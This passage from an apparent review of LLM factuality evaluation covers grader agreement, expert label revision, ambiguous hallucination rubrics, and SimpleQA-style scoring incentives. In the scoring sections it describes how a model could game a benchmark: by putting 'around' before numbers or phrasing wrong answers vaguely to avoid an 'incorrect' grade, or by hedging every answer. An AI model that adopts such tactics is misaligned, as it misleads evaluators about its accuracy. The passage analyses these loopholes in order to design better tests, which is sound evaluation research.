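The counts are pairs of labels for the same section. Alpha, like kappa, falls when one label is rare, and only about 10% of the first-pass labels here were "error". Two labels drawn at random would differ about 18% of the time (2 × 0.10 × 0.90), and the graders differed 15.5% of the time, so

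$$\alpha = 1-\frac{0.155}{0.182}\approx 0.15$$

If half of the labels had been "error", graders would have disagreed 50% of the time by chance alone, and the same 15.5% disagreement rate would give an alpha of 0.69.

But the first-pass graders rarely found the same errors. When at least one grader in a pair flagged an error, the other flagged it too in only 13% of cases. The practitioners rarely used the label "no error", because every section they saw was already suspected of containing one. They usually agreed that a section contained an error, but they agreed that a section had no error only twice and disagreed 22 times. With so few sections cleared by both, their alpha of 0.05 is also very uncertain.

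The remaining splits, 19% among practitioners and 33% among fact-checkers, probably involve more judgement than the first-pass omissions did. The adjudicators knew that each section might contain an error and had read the same comments about it. The fact-checkers also chose their own sources, so two of them could reach different verdicts by finding different web pages. Cecil and Freedman can't say how many of the splits came from fatigue or wrong clicks, because they didn't ask adjudicators to repeat their work.

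One dispute between the two groups concerns the claim that Rocky Mountain spotted fever can potentially cause long-term fatigue and dizziness. A fact-checker found no mention of this on the websites of major hospitals and treated the claim as a fabrication. A practitioner accepted it as a possible complication for some people. They may disagree about the medicine, but they also seem to differ on whether a claim is an error when standard sources don't mention it.

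Graders can also agree on a label while disagreeing about a fact. Another answer included the claim that people with cystic fibrosis typically need 200–300% of the standard number of calories. A fact-checker found a hospital document stating that many teenagers with the disease need 30–50% more than other teenagers, but a practitioner thought that many children do need two to three times the usual amount. Both labelled the section a major error because it contained other mistakes, so their labels don't show that they disagreed about calories.

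### Revising expert labels

Evaluators can measure how often graders are wrong by using hidden test questions with known answers. *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) used such questions to test PhD students who were checking AI-written research reports in their own specialities. Most of the hidden claims were sentences that the researchers had taken from real reports and altered to make false. The rest were narrow claims that they had confirmed against a cited source.

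Working alone, the students labelled 60.8% of the hidden claims correctly. Huang and colleagues then had them revise their labels in three rounds:

1. An AI agent checks the same claims and gives a verdict and a reason for each.
2. Where the agent disagrees with the current label, the student compares its reason with the existing one.
3. If the agent's reason is stronger, the student changes the label.
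4. The next round repeats this with a stronger agent.

Accuracy on the hidden claims rose to 80.4%, then 85.3%, and finally 90.9%. Huang and colleagues score a new model on their benchmark only after this kind of audit, so that the model doesn't lose points for correctly disagreeing with a wrong label.

The first round also shows how AI-written reasons affect people. Students switched to the correct label 80% of the time when they were wrong and the agent was right, and to the incorrect label 17% of the time when they were right and the agent was wrong. So they were much better at telling good reasons from bad than if they had simply deferred to the agent, but bad reasons still sometimes persuaded them. The student and the agent were both wrong on another 11% of the claims, and the students corrected none of those.

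These figures apply to claims with a definite answer. Researchers can't plant a known answer for "Remote work usually raises productivity" without first choosing what the claim means. Huang and colleagues had the experts relabel the ordinary claims about a month later, and 92.7% of the labels stayed the same. However, the experts could see the agents' verdicts and reasons while relabeling, so the result is less informative than a true repeat test.

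New evidence can overturn a label that was reasonable at the time. SciFact, a dataset of scientific claims, labels as true the claim that ADHD medication doesn't increase the risk of serious cardiovascular events in young and middle-aged adults. The study behind that label found no increase, but later studies with longer follow-up found a modest increase in cardiovascular disease. The answer may still depend on whether "serious cardiovascular events" covers the wider range of conditions in the later studies.

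### Do faulty labels make AI models look worse than they are?

If a human label is wrong, a model that gives the right answer loses a point. *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (Nahum, Calderon and colleagues, 2024) estimated that 6% to 21% of the labels in several existing datasets were wrong, and that models could perform up to 15% better with corrected labels. Seo and colleagues also corrected labels to build ClearFacts, a fact-checking benchmark.

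Huang and colleagues ran their AI fact-checker on ExpertQA, a set of AI answers that experts had labelled sentence by sentence. It disagreed with 90 of 200 labels. Fourteen of those 90 sentences made no claim that could be checked, such as those advising the user to narrow down the question. Experts relabelled 30 of the others without seeing the original label or the AI's verdict, and agreed with the AI on 28. This is good evidence that many of the original labels were wrong, because the experts couldn't defer to the AI's verdict. However, they could use search engines and AI tools, which may share some of the fact-checker's errors.

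The result for another dataset, Factcheck-Bench, is harder to interpret. The AI disagreed with 36 of 200 labels, and Huang and colleagues judged that 32 of these disagreements probably reflected "annotation noise". Some of these labels do look wrong, such as "false" for the claim that calculating with an abacus doesn't need large amounts of energy. But the 32 also include subjective and ambiguous claims. For example, the dataset marks "Lawson was first established in 1975" as true, which is correct for the Japanese company of that name. Huang and colleagues changed the label to false because the brand goes back to an American dairy store from 1939. They read the claim differently, and calling the original label noise makes it sound like a mistake.

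They also reviewed only the cases where the AI and the dataset disagreed. A review like this can raise the AI's measured accuracy but never lower it, because nobody checks for cases where the AI and the dataset agree on a wrong answer.

*Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues, 2026) argues that they do, using two datasets of news summaries, QAGS-C and SummEval. GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash checked each summary against its article, explained their verdicts and quoted any unsupported words. Where the two models and the dataset label didn't all agree, two of the researchers decided the case. They overturned the dataset label in 22 of the 41 such cases in QAGS-C. In SummEval, they reviewed the first 100 of 242 cases and overturned the label in 78. On QAGS-C, GPT-5 Mini's accuracy rose from 86.0% to 90.2% and Gemini's from 87.7% to 96.2%.

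The procedure for settling ties favoured the models. If the two adjudicators still disagreed after discussing a case, the final label was decided by a vote that counted their two labels, the two models' labels and the dataset's label. The adjudicators' votes cancel out in such cases, so two models that agree always outvote the dataset. This is an odd rule for a study of whether the models are right, but it can't explain the whole result. The adjudicators agreed from the start on 36 of the 41 QAGS-C cases, so the vote decided five at most. Even if the vote wrongly favoured the models in all five, Gemini would still score about 94% and GPT-5 Mini about 88%.

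A more serious problem is that the adjudicators could read an argument for each model's verdict but none for the dataset label. Atasoy and colleagues concede that these arguments may have influenced the decisions. The adjudicators also applied their own definitions of hallucination, and chose "hallucinated" in 83% of the disputed QAGS-C cases and 73% of those in SummEval. Some of the overturned labels may therefore reflect a stricter standard than the original annotators used. A second pair of adjudicators, given a shared definition and only the articles and summaries, could have shown how much the arguments and definitions mattered.

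Faulty labels seem likely to make AI fact-checkers look worse than they are, though the size of the effect is much less certain. The main evidence is the blind review of ExpertQA. This doesn't mean that benchmarks underestimate how truthful chatbots are. In MDHJudgments, adjudication made GPT-5 look far better as a grader. Only 2% of the errors it flagged were real according to the first-pass graders' unanimous labels, compared with 90% after adjudication (about 82% when Cecil and Freedman ran it again). But the same corrections made the chatbots that wrote the answers look worse, because hundreds of their errors had previously gone unnoticed.

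## How do AI graders interpret an ambiguous standard?

An AI grader gets its standard from a prompt. If the prompt asks whether an answer contains a hallucination, the grader can check for faithfulness to the reference or for factual correctness, as in the *Pride and Prejudice* example. Valjakka and colleagues tested how much the choice of meaning changes the labels and whether different AI graders respond to the same wording the same way.

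### Two standards for one word

Both standards can be written as formulas. Let $C(a)$ be the claims in an answer $a$, and $F$ the set of untrue specific details, such as wrong names or dates. $R\models c$ means that the reference supports the claim $c$, and $R\models\neg c$ that it contradicts $c$. The answer counts as a hallucination if:

$$\text{Faithfulness:}\quad R\not\models c\ \text{ for some } c\in C(a)$$

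$$\text{Correctness:}\quad R\models\neg c\ \text{ or }\ c\in F\ \text{ for some } c\in C(a)$$

A short reference contradicts very little, but it also supports very little.

One question in the study asks which city the River Yarra flows through, and the reference answer is "Melbourne". Four possible answers show where the standards differ:

| Answer | Faithfulness | Correctness |
|---|---|---|
| Melbourne | pass | pass |
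| Melbourne, the capital of Victoria | hallucination | pass |
| Melbourne, the capital of Tasmania | hallucination | hallucination |
| Sydney | hallucination | hallucination |

The readings differ only on a correct answer that adds a true detail. One model in the study gave essentially this answer, and GPT-5-mini, grading for faithfulness, labelled it a hallucination.

A true reference can't support a false claim, so if the reference is true, any answer that fails for correctness also fails for faithfulness. A grader that applies the faithfulness standard in a test of correctness should therefore fail many correct answers but pass few incorrect ones. A careless grader would probably make both kinds of error, so comparing how often each kind occurs helps show whether the grader is applying the wrong standard.

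### The same answers under different prompts

Valjakka and colleagues took 300 questions from three datasets: TriviaQA (trivia), HotpotQA (questions that require combining facts) and TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions). Three small models, Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B, each answered every question, giving 900 answers. The main human annotator labelled all of them for factual correctness and could look up details that the reference didn't settle.

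Seven AI graders then labelled the same answers using three prompts:

- **The faithfulness prompt** states the faithfulness standard and tells the grader not to use outside knowledge.
- **The correctness prompt** states the correctness standard. It explains that a detail can be missing from the reference without contradicting it, and takes the grader through up to five questions.
- **The extended correctness prompt** adds rules for special cases, such as a reference answer that is itself "unknown".

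The graders differed most on Mistral's 300 answers, of which the human annotator had labelled 153 as hallucinations:

| AI grader | Kappa, faithfulness prompt | Good answers flagged / bad answers passed | Kappa, correctness prompt | Good answers flagged / bad answers passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.021 | 144 / 0 | 0.619 | 40 / 17 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.194 | 117 / 2 | 0.626 | 32 / 24 |
| GPT-5-nano | 0.389 | 72 / 19 | 0.601 | 23 / 37 |
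| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.693 | 28 / 18 | 0.706 | 24 / 20 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.378 | 60 / 33 | 0.496 | 15 / 61 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.213 | 89 / 28 | 0.428 | 34 / 52 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.278 | 65 / 43 | 0.218 | 2 / 117 |

With the faithfulness prompt, GPT-5.4 labelled 297 of the 300 answers as hallucinations. It caught every bad answer but also flagged 144 of the 147 good ones, so its agreement with the human annotator was barely above chance. GPT-5.4's labels gave Mistral a hallucination rate of 99% under the faithfulness prompt and 59% under the correctness prompt. Claude's labels gave rates of 54% and 52%, close to the human annotator's 51%.

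The faithfulness prompt states its standard fairly explicitly, and GPT-5.4 seems to have followed it more closely than Claude, which apparently let many true additions pass despite the instruction to rely on the reference alone. Claude agreed with the human annotator because the human was also using a different standard from the one in the prompt. GPT-5.4's labels might have been better for an evaluator who wanted to test faithfulness, but Valjakka and colleagues didn't collect human labels for faithfulness, so we can't tell from their data.

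GPT-5.4 and Claude are both strong graders, but they applied the same written definition very differently. The paper describes this gap as a difference in how graders interpret an ambiguous criterion by default, and leaves its cause open. Claude may have read "supported" loosely, as "consistent with the reference", or given more weight to the usual meaning of "hallucination" than to the definition in the prompt.

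GPT-5.4's agreement was low on Llama's and Gemma's answers as well as Mistral's. With the faithfulness prompt, its kappa was 0.31 for Llama and 0.24 for Gemma. With the correctness prompt, these values rose to 0.78 and 0.77, not far below the 0.81 between two people. The extended prompt didn't consistently raise them further.

### Separating the standard from the length of the prompt

The correctness prompt is also longer and more structured than the faithfulness prompt, which could have helped the graders. To check, Valjakka and colleagues wrote a structured version of the faithfulness prompt and a short version of the correctness prompt. GPT-5-mini graded all 900 answers with all four prompts. Its kappa with the human labels was:

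| Standard | Short prompt | Structured prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | 0.41 | 0.31 |
| Correctness | 0.71 | 0.74 |

Changing the standard changed 30% of the labels with the short prompts and 34% with the structured ones. Changing the structure while keeping the standard changed 10% of the labels for faithfulness and 4% for correctness. The short correctness prompt has a two-sentence definition instead of a list of questions. The second sentence says that true information missing from the reference isn't a hallucination. This definition was enough to get most of the benefit for GPT-5-mini, but nobody ran this control on the other six graders.

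Another experiment tested whether extra details caused GPT-5-mini to flag good answers. The researchers took 140 answers that two people had both passed. They then had another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, cut each one down to its core answer, allowing it only to delete words. People checked the shortened answers and rejected two, leaving 138. The average length fell from 48 words to 16.

Using the faithfulness prompt, GPT-5-mini flagged 73 of the 138 full answers (52.9%) but only 32 of the shortened ones (23.2%). Cutting the extra material removed the flag from 45 answers and added one to 4 others. The full version of one of those 45 answers correctly names *The Catcher in the Rye* as J. D. Salinger's most famous novel, then describes its plot at length.

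Extra details therefore account for many of the wrongly flagged answers, but 28 answers failed in both versions. Length itself may also matter. Even with the correctness prompt, the three best graders disagreed with the human annotator on 4–5% of the shortest answers and 18–19% of the longest complete ones. A longer answer contains more details that a grader can misjudge, and shortening it removes those details whichever standard the grader applies.

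### Standards hidden in a formula

Some evaluators replace the AI grader with a formula that measures how closely the answer resembles the reference. Valjakka and colleagues cite four earlier studies of hallucination detectors that did this with ROUGE-L, a score for how many words two texts share in the same order. Those studies counted an answer as correct if it scored above a cut-off of 0.3 or 0.5.

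The full answer about the River Yarra has 19 words, and the reference has one. The answer contains the whole reference, so recall is 1, but only 1 of its 19 words matches, so precision is 1/19. The usual way of combining the two gives

$$\frac{2\times\frac{1}{19}\times 1}{\frac{1}{19}+1}=0.1$$

With either cut-off, a true answer would count as a hallucination just because it is a full sentence. On the 900 answers, the cut-offs that best matched the human labels were between 0.03 and 0.07, and kappa at those cut-offs was only 0.40 to 0.48. The earlier studies may have used shorter answers, for which a higher cut-off is less harsh. But a formula like this penalises extra words even if nobody has decided that true additions should count as hallucinations.

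### When the clearer standard made a grader worse

The correctness prompt generally improved grading, but Llama-3-8B was the main exception. It went from flagging too many of Mistral's answers to flagging too few, and passed 117 of the 153 bad ones. Its kappa also fell from 0.37 to 0.30 on its own answers, though it rose from 0.23 to 0.47 on Gemma's.

The researchers gave all seven graders six simple test cases, including a correct answer with a true addition and a correct answer with a false one. Every grader got all six right, so Llama hadn't simply failed to understand the rule. The researchers think small models have trouble applying the rule reliably to realistic answers.

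The AI graders' limited knowledge may also contribute. A grader can check faithfulness by comparing two short texts, but checking whether an extra detail is correct requires other information. The human annotator could search the web, whereas the AI graders had only the reference and what they had learned in training. A small model that can't identify a date as false will tend to pass it. The other two small models, Gemma and Qwen, also passed more of Mistral's bad answers under the correctness prompt, although their overall agreement improved. An evaluator who replaces the faithfulness standard with correctness may therefore also need a stronger grader, or one that can search.

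### Reversing the meaning of a rubric

Rewording a rubric can only help if the grader's labels depend on the wording. Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested this with the clinicians' criteria from HealthBench, the medical chatbot test on which physicians often disagreed. The procedure was:

1. The researchers sampled 1,000 conversations, with answers from a Gemma model and a LLaMA model.
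2. Another model, Mistral-7B, rewrote each criterion so that it meant the opposite, and the researchers inspected the results.
3. An AI grader, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, judged the same answer against the original criterion and the reversed one.

An answer that satisfies a criterion should violate the opposite criterion, and vice versa. When given the opposite criterion, Qwen reversed its verdict for only 16.8% of Gemma's answers and 32.2% of LLaMA's.

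In nearly all the remaining cases, Qwen decided that the answer violated both criteria. This happened 82.4% of the time for Gemma and 64.7% for LLaMA. It almost never decided that an answer satisfied both. Some of the judgments that an answer violated both may have been correct. Suppose the original criterion is "gives the correct dose" and the reversed one is "gives an incorrect dose". An answer that mentions no dose violates both. The reversed criterion would have to be "does not give the correct dose" for one of the two always to hold. The researchers' manual check may have caught faulty reversals like "gives an incorrect dose", but they don't report how strict it was.

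A companion experiment avoids this problem by keeping the criterion the same and having Mistral-7B write one answer to satisfy it and one to violate it. Qwen got both right in 37.7% of 493 pairs and both wrong in 17.8%. In the rest, it gave the two answers the same verdict. Random guessing would get both right 25% of the time and both wrong 25% of the time, so Qwen did only somewhat better than chance. Some answers may not have satisfied or violated the criterion as intended, but Qwen also seems to have been a poor grader for this task, whatever the wording of the rubric.

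Bagaria and colleagues tested only one small, older grader, on health criteria that cover more than truthfulness, so their results don't show that AI graders in general ignore rubrics. Valjakka and colleagues also used a Qwen2.5-7B model, and its kappa rose on all three sets of answers when they changed the standard. GPT-5.4 changed its labels far more than Qwen did.

Still, their result is a good reason not to assume that a better rubric produces better labels. An evaluator who rewrites a rubric can test the grader on answers that the old and new standards should label differently, such as correct answers with true additions. These should be real answers, because Llama-3-8B passed all six simple test cases but then accepted most of Mistral's bad answers.

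### Five models and 997 claims from users

The studies above compare AI graders using fixed rubrics and, in Valjakka and colleagues' case, reference answers. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) compares the verdicts of five leading models that had no reference answer and did their own web searches. Its researchers are from Lenz, Bocconi University and the American College of Sofia. Lenz runs a fact-checking service, so it has an interest in showing that people shouldn't rely on a single model, but it has published the data and code.

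The five models judged 997 claims that users had submitted to Lenz. Each model labeled each claim "true", "mostly true", "mixed", "mostly false" or "false", and gave its confidence from 1 to 10. All five chose the same label for 365 claims, and at least one model chose a different label for the other 632 (63%).

A scale can create disagreement if its labels overlap. For example, a claim can be both true and misleading, and "misleading" was one of the four labels in the first version of the study, from May 2026. The 63% comes from the second version, from July, which replaced "misleading" with "mixed" and "mostly false" and defined every label. "Misleading" can't explain any of that 63%. The researchers warn against comparing the two versions' results, and the models and claims also changed, so nobody can tell how much disagreement "misleading" caused in the first version.

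The five-label scale still seems to have created much of the disagreement:

| Largest gap between two models' labels | Claims | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 365 | 37% |
| One step, such as "true" and "mostly true" | 400 | 40% |
| Two steps, such as "true" and "mixed" | 123 | 12% |
| Three steps, such as "true" and "mostly false" | 75 | 8% |
| "True" and "false" | 34 | 3% |

In nearly two-thirds of the disagreements, the graders' labels were only one step apart. If the researchers had merged "true" with "mostly true" and "false" with "mostly false", the 232 claims with wider gaps would still count as disagreements. Most of the other 400 probably wouldn't, because only 6% of all labels were "mixed". The disagreement rate would then be closer to 23% than to 63%.

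The models also seem to put the line between "true" and "mostly true" in different places:

| Share of claims labelled | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Sonar Deep Research | Grok 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 51% | 41% | 60% | 32% | 59% |
| Mostly true | 20% | 26% | 7% | 28% | 14% |
| Either | 71% | 67% | 67% | 60% | 73% |

Gemini labelled almost twice as many claims "true" as Sonar did, a gap of 28 percentage points. When "true" and "mostly true" are combined, the gap between the two models is 7 points, and the widest gap between any two models is 13. The prompt defines "mostly true" as largely accurate with minor caveats or omissions. This is vague in the same way as "usually" in the remote-work example, because almost any claim needs some caveat and each model has to decide when a caveat matters.

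### Would an "unknown" label have helped?

The scale had no label for "unknown". In early tests, some models refused to judge certain claims while others always gave a verdict. The researchers therefore forced a choice, so that they could compare the models' judgements rather than their willingness to answer. They also argue that an abstention doesn't help users who want a claim checked.

The confidence ratings allow a rough estimate of how an "unknown" label would have affected disagreement. For 149 claims, at least one model rated its confidence at 6 or below. The models disagreed on 86% of these claims and were two or more steps apart on 54%. If a model had answered "unknown" for each of these claims and the researchers had then excluded them, the models would still have disagreed on 59% of the remaining 848 claims and been two or more steps apart on 18%. The label would thus have reduced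 the rate of wider disagreements more noticeably than the overall rate of disagreement.

This estimate is uncertain because the models use the confidence scale differently, and a model with low confidence might still choose to give a verdict. If the researchers had kept those claims and counted "unknown" as another label, the disagreement rate might even have risen, since one model could answer "unknown" where the other four answered "true".

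Lenz had also rewritten the users' claims to remove ambiguous wording, but some of the widest splits still seem to come from graders reading the claims differently. For the claim "Slavery is illegal in every country in the world", Gemini chose "true", Claude and Grok chose "mostly true", and GPT and Sonar chose "false". The answer may depend on whether "illegal" means that no law lets one person own another or that the law makes doing so a crime. Another claim gives a minimum value for the electrical losses of an "in-service (aged)" sample of transformer oil but omits the sample's age. The best answer might be "It depends", but the scale has no label for that.

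Other splits have more to do with evidence. One claim is that a downloadable dataset includes a field called "required annual change". Anyone who opens the file can check this, yet the models' labels ranged from "true" to "false". The models did their own searches, and some presumably never found the file. The study can't show how many disagreements came from evidence and how many from interpretation. Each model also judged each claim only once, so some splits may be due to chance.

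The researchers nevertheless treat the 63% as a lower bound on error. They reason that only one label can be the most accurate, so when models choose different labels, at least one must be wrong. This doesn't follow if a claim has two fair readings or lies on the border between two labels. The researchers concede that some claims may reasonably fit more than one label, but still regard the disagreement as a sign of substantial error. The 23% with wider gaps is stronger evidence of error, although a claim like the one about slavery can produce a wide gap without any model making a factual mistake.

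### Short factual answers

AI graders agree far more often when questions have clear answers. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) studied how well models recall facts from Wikipedia. Graders based on Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 chose the same label for 98.2% of 4,160 short responses.

Their scale had four labels: "correct", "incorrect" for answers that contradict the reference, "partially" for answers that are right but more general or more specific than the reference, and "other" for answers that are missing or impossible to verify. In early tests, including "partially" made the grading more stable. It may have helped because it describes a particular kind of answer rather than a degree of accuracy, as "mostly true" does.

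In most of the roughly 75 disagreements, Gemini chose "partially" or "other" and GPT-5 chose a more definite label. One question asks for the name of the wall around a church in Ollur, India. The reference answer is "Elephant Wall", and a model answered "Perimeter Wall". GPT-5 labelled this "incorrect", while Gemini labelled it "other" because the answer describes the wall accurately but doesn't name it. As with the true detail about Melbourne, the graders had to decide whether an answer that doesn't match the reference also contradicts it.

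Clear guidelines didn't remove every disagreement. The guidelines allowed graders to accept "Kasur" for "Kasur District", but GPT-5 still labelled that answer "partially". Calderon and colleagues thought Gemini was right in most of the disputed cases they examined. This didn't surprise them, because they had used Gemini to refine the prompt.

The 98.2% is good evidence that strong AI graders don't disagree at random, and that much of the disagreement in the Lenz study came from its claims, its scale and the models' separate searches. But Calderon and colleagues chose their questions to make grading easy. They started with about 5,000 candidate facts and discarded any fact if a question about it had more than one answer or needed clarification, which left 2,150. The models also had to reply with the answer alone, so there were few extra details to grade.

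## How are hedged, approximate and partial answers graded?

Many answers to short factual questions are not clearly right or wrong. A model may give a rough figure, name only one of the two people asked for, or begin with "I think". The grader then has to decide whether the model answered the question at all, which affects the score because many tests penalise a wrong answer more than a missing one.

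### The SimpleQA rule

The best-known rule comes from SimpleQA, OpenAI's test of 4,326 short factual questions. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) defines three labels. An answer is "correct" if it contains the whole reference answer and doesn't contradict it, "incorrect" if it contradicts the reference answer in any way, and "not attempted" if it leaves out part of the reference answer but doesn't contradict it.

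An AI grader applies the labels with the help of worked examples. One of them asks how many citations a famous paper has, and the reference answer is "120k":

| Answer | Label |
|---|---|
| "120k", "124k", "115k" | correct |
| "113k", "100k" | incorrect |
| "around 100k", "more than 50k" | not attempted |

A number has to match the reference to its last significant figure. In effect, it passes if it rounds to 120k, so 115k passes and 113k doesn't. The prompt labels the answers in the last row "not attempted" because they "neither confirm nor contradict" the reference. That reason fits "more than 50k", which is true but not very informative. It fits "around 100k" less well, because a grader could call that answer correct if they think "around" allows an error of 20%, or wrong if they think it allows 5%. "Around" is vague in the same way as "usually", and with the label "not attempted" the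 grader doesn't have to choose a cut-off.

Other hedges don't have this effect. Under the prompt's rules, a false statement is incorrect even if the model adds "I think" or "it is possible that", so "I think it's 100k" should be incorrect. A hedged answer that contains the right information is correct.

Partial answers can also be graded as either incorrect or not attempted. When the question asks for the names of Barack Obama's children, "Malia." is graded as incorrect, while an answer that names Malia and expresses uncertainty about the other child is graded as not attempted. Both give the same name, but the first seems to imply that there is only one child.

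Wei and colleagues read 300 graded answers and disagreed with the grader about only two. This suggests that the grader is reliable on ordinary answers, but they don't say how many of the 300 were borderline.

### What SimpleQA Verified changed

Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025), in *SimpleQA Verified*, went looking for the borderline cases. They had the SimpleQA grader label the same answers ten times each, with the randomness turned up, and read the answers whose labels varied most. These included approximate numbers, soft refusals and correct answers with extra information. The researchers, who work at Google, then cut the test to 1,000 questions and changed the rule in several ways:

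- Each numerical reference comes with an acceptable range. For "120k" in the prompt's example, the range is 118k to 122k, so 115k and 124k are now incorrect.
- A list of guesses, such as "either Malia and Sasha, or Malia and Jackie", moves from incorrect to not attempted, unless the model settles on one of them.
- The grader ignores anything beyond the direct answer, as long as it doesn't contradict the reference.

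"Around 100k" is still not attempted.

The ranges made the 120k example stricter but the test more lenient overall. For instance, a model answered that 8,333 UN Volunteers served in 2019, when the reference was 8,282. The old grader marked this incorrect, but the new one accepts anything from 8,199 to 8,365. Rewriting the references this way raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score from 56.5 to 58.4 on the same 1,073 questions, the equivalent of about 20 more correct answers.

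A stated range removes the grader's discretion, but somebody still has to choose the range. In their guidelines, Haas and colleagues suggest a margin of about 5% for most numbers above 10,000. For 120k, the range would be 114k to 126k, and "115k" would be correct again. The example in their prompt, however, uses a margin of less than 2%.

### The same answers under other rubrics

Researchers often write their own variants of the rule. *Cortex* (2026) uses a shortened version in which incomplete answers count as incorrect, and "not attempted" covers answers too vague to make a factual claim. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) adds a label for partial answers and keeps "not attempted" for refusals and missing answers. *Long-Document QA with Chain-of-Structured-Thought and Fine-Tuned SLMs* (2026) uses only the labels "true" and "false". It counts numbers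 that match after rounding, such as 1.98 for 2, as true and "I don't know" as false.

None of these three prompts discusses the 120k example, so their rows below show the labels that their wording seems to call for:

| Rubric | "115k" | "113k" | "around 100k" | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | correct | incorrect | not attempted | not attempted |
| SimpleQA Verified | incorrect | incorrect | not attempted | not attempted |
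| *Cortex* | incorrect | incorrect | incorrect or not attempted | not attempted |
| *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* | correct | incorrect | incorrect or partial | not attempted |
| *Long-Document QA with Chain-of-Structured-Thought and Fine-Tuned SLMs* | true | false | false | false |

Only "113k" gets the same verdict everywhere.

Some rubrics go further and reward hedging. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II* (Şenol, Bernard and Liu, 2026) sorts answers into abstentions, hedges, confident correct answers and confident wrong ones. One of its scores is the share of answers that are abstentions or hedges, and another is the share that aren't confident and wrong. A hedged false answer therefore earns full credit on both, while the SimpleQA grader would usually mark it incorrect. The more generous rule makes some sense for this test because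 it is meant to ask questions the model can't answer, many of them about invented people or about events after the model's training data ends. But a model that hedged every answer would get full marks on both scores.

### When vagueness pays and when guessing pays

SimpleQA's main score combines two figures: the share of all questions that the model gets right, and the share it gets right among those it attempts. With $c$ correct answers, $i$ incorrect ones and $n$ not attempted, their harmonic mean is

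$$F=\frac{2c}{2c+2i+n}$$

An incorrect answer adds 2 to the F-score's denominator and an unattempted one adds only 1. Suppose a model gets 40 of 100 questions right and 60 wrong. Its error rate is 60% and its F-score is 40%. If it had phrased 20 of the wrong answers so vaguely that the grader marked them "not attempted", its error rate would be 40% and its F-score 44%, with the same 40 correct answers.

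A model might gain by putting "around" before every numerical answer, without needing to know which ones are doubtful. If the grader follows the 120k example literally, adding "around" changes a wrong number's grade from incorrect to not attempted. It presumably leaves a right number correct, because the answer still contains the reference. Only about 15% of SimpleQA's questions have numerical answers, so the gain would be limited, and graders may not apply the example so literally.

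Haas and colleagues count a list of several guesses as not attempted so that models don't benefit from listing them. This helps if the grader would otherwise sometimes accept a list because one of the guesses is right. But under the original prompt, the grader was supposed to mark these lists incorrect, which is penalized more heavily than not attempted. If the grader follows both rules faithfully, a model that lists its guesses does better under the new rule than under the old one.

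Other tests report only accuracy, the share of all questions answered correctly. A vague answer then earns nothing, and neither does "I don't know", so a model does best by guessing. Two OpenAI models show how much the choice of score can matter. The first three columns give their results on SimpleQA in percent, and the last two follow from them:

| | Correct | Incorrect | No answer | F-score | Correct minus incorrect |
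|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0 | 20.8 | 63.2 | 23.4 | −4.8 |
| o4-mini | 20.6 | 76.8 | 2.6 | 20.9 | −56.2 |

o4-mini scores higher than GPT-5-mini on accuracy, even though it gives almost four times as many wrong answers. GPT-5-mini is slightly ahead on F-score, and far ahead when a point is subtracted for each error.

The F-score still rewards a good deal of guessing. A guess can raise it even when the model is less than 50% sure, the threshold Wei and colleagues give. Replacing an abstention with a guess adds 1 to the denominator and, if the guess is right, 2 to the numerator. If the guess has probability $p$ of being right, it raises the score on average when $2p>F$, or $p>F/2$. A model with an F-score of 40% should therefore guess whenever it is more than 20% sure.

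### Stating the penalty in the question

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that this kind of scoring helps explain why models keep stating falsehoods with confidence. Three of the four researchers worked at OpenAI. They published a revised version in *Nature* in 2026, as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. Their argument has two parts:

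1. Early training, in which a model learns to predict text, produces errors even if the text contains none. Some facts, such as an obscure person's birthday, follow no pattern and appear only once or never, so the model can't learn them reliably.
2. Later training could teach the model to admit that it doesn't know. But developers choose between models using tests that give no credit for this. If a correct answer scores 1 and everything else scores 0, a guess with probability $p$ of being right earns $p$ on average and an abstention earns 0. Guessing is better however small $p$ is.

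Of the ten influential tests the researchers examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, has an AI grader rate answers to real users' requests from 1 to 10. Its rubric suggests 5 or 6 for a fair answer that contains factual errors, and 3 or 4 for one that doesn't help the user. "I don't know" would probably get a 3 or 4.

This is strong evidence of what the tests reward but weaker evidence that they cause the behaviour, because developers also look at other things and GPT-5-mini often abstains despite the incentive.

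Penalties for wrong answers are an old idea. Kalai and colleagues propose adding them to existing tests and stating the penalty in the question itself, so that the model knows when a guess is worthwhile. Suppose the question says that a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses 3, and "I don't know" earns 0. The expected score from answering is

$$p\times 1-(1-p)\times 3=4p-3$$

This is above zero only if $p$ is more than 0.75. A model that is 80% sure can expect 0.2 points from answering, and one that is 60% sure can expect to lose 0.6. In general, with a penalty of $L$, answering pays when $p>L/(1+L)$. (The 2025 version gives a penalty of 2 for the 75% threshold, but its own formula gives 3, and the *Nature* version has the correct figure.)

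The *Nature* version includes an experiment with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 on all the SimpleQA questions. To reduce errors, the researchers had each model answer twice, compare the two answers, and abstain if they were inconsistent. When the question didn't mention scoring, this lowered GPT-5's accuracy from 49% to 42%, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the method. When the question stated the scoring rule, the method helped under every penalty they tried. With a penalty of 1, it raised GPT-5's average score from 0.18 to 0.30. When the question told the model never to abstain, the model picked the better of its two answers, and accuracy rose from 50% to 51%.

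Telling the models to guess also put GPT-5-mini ahead of o4-mini in accuracy, at 21.8% to 20.2%, reversing their order in the table above. GPT-5-mini had scored lower there because it abstained more often, not because it knew less.

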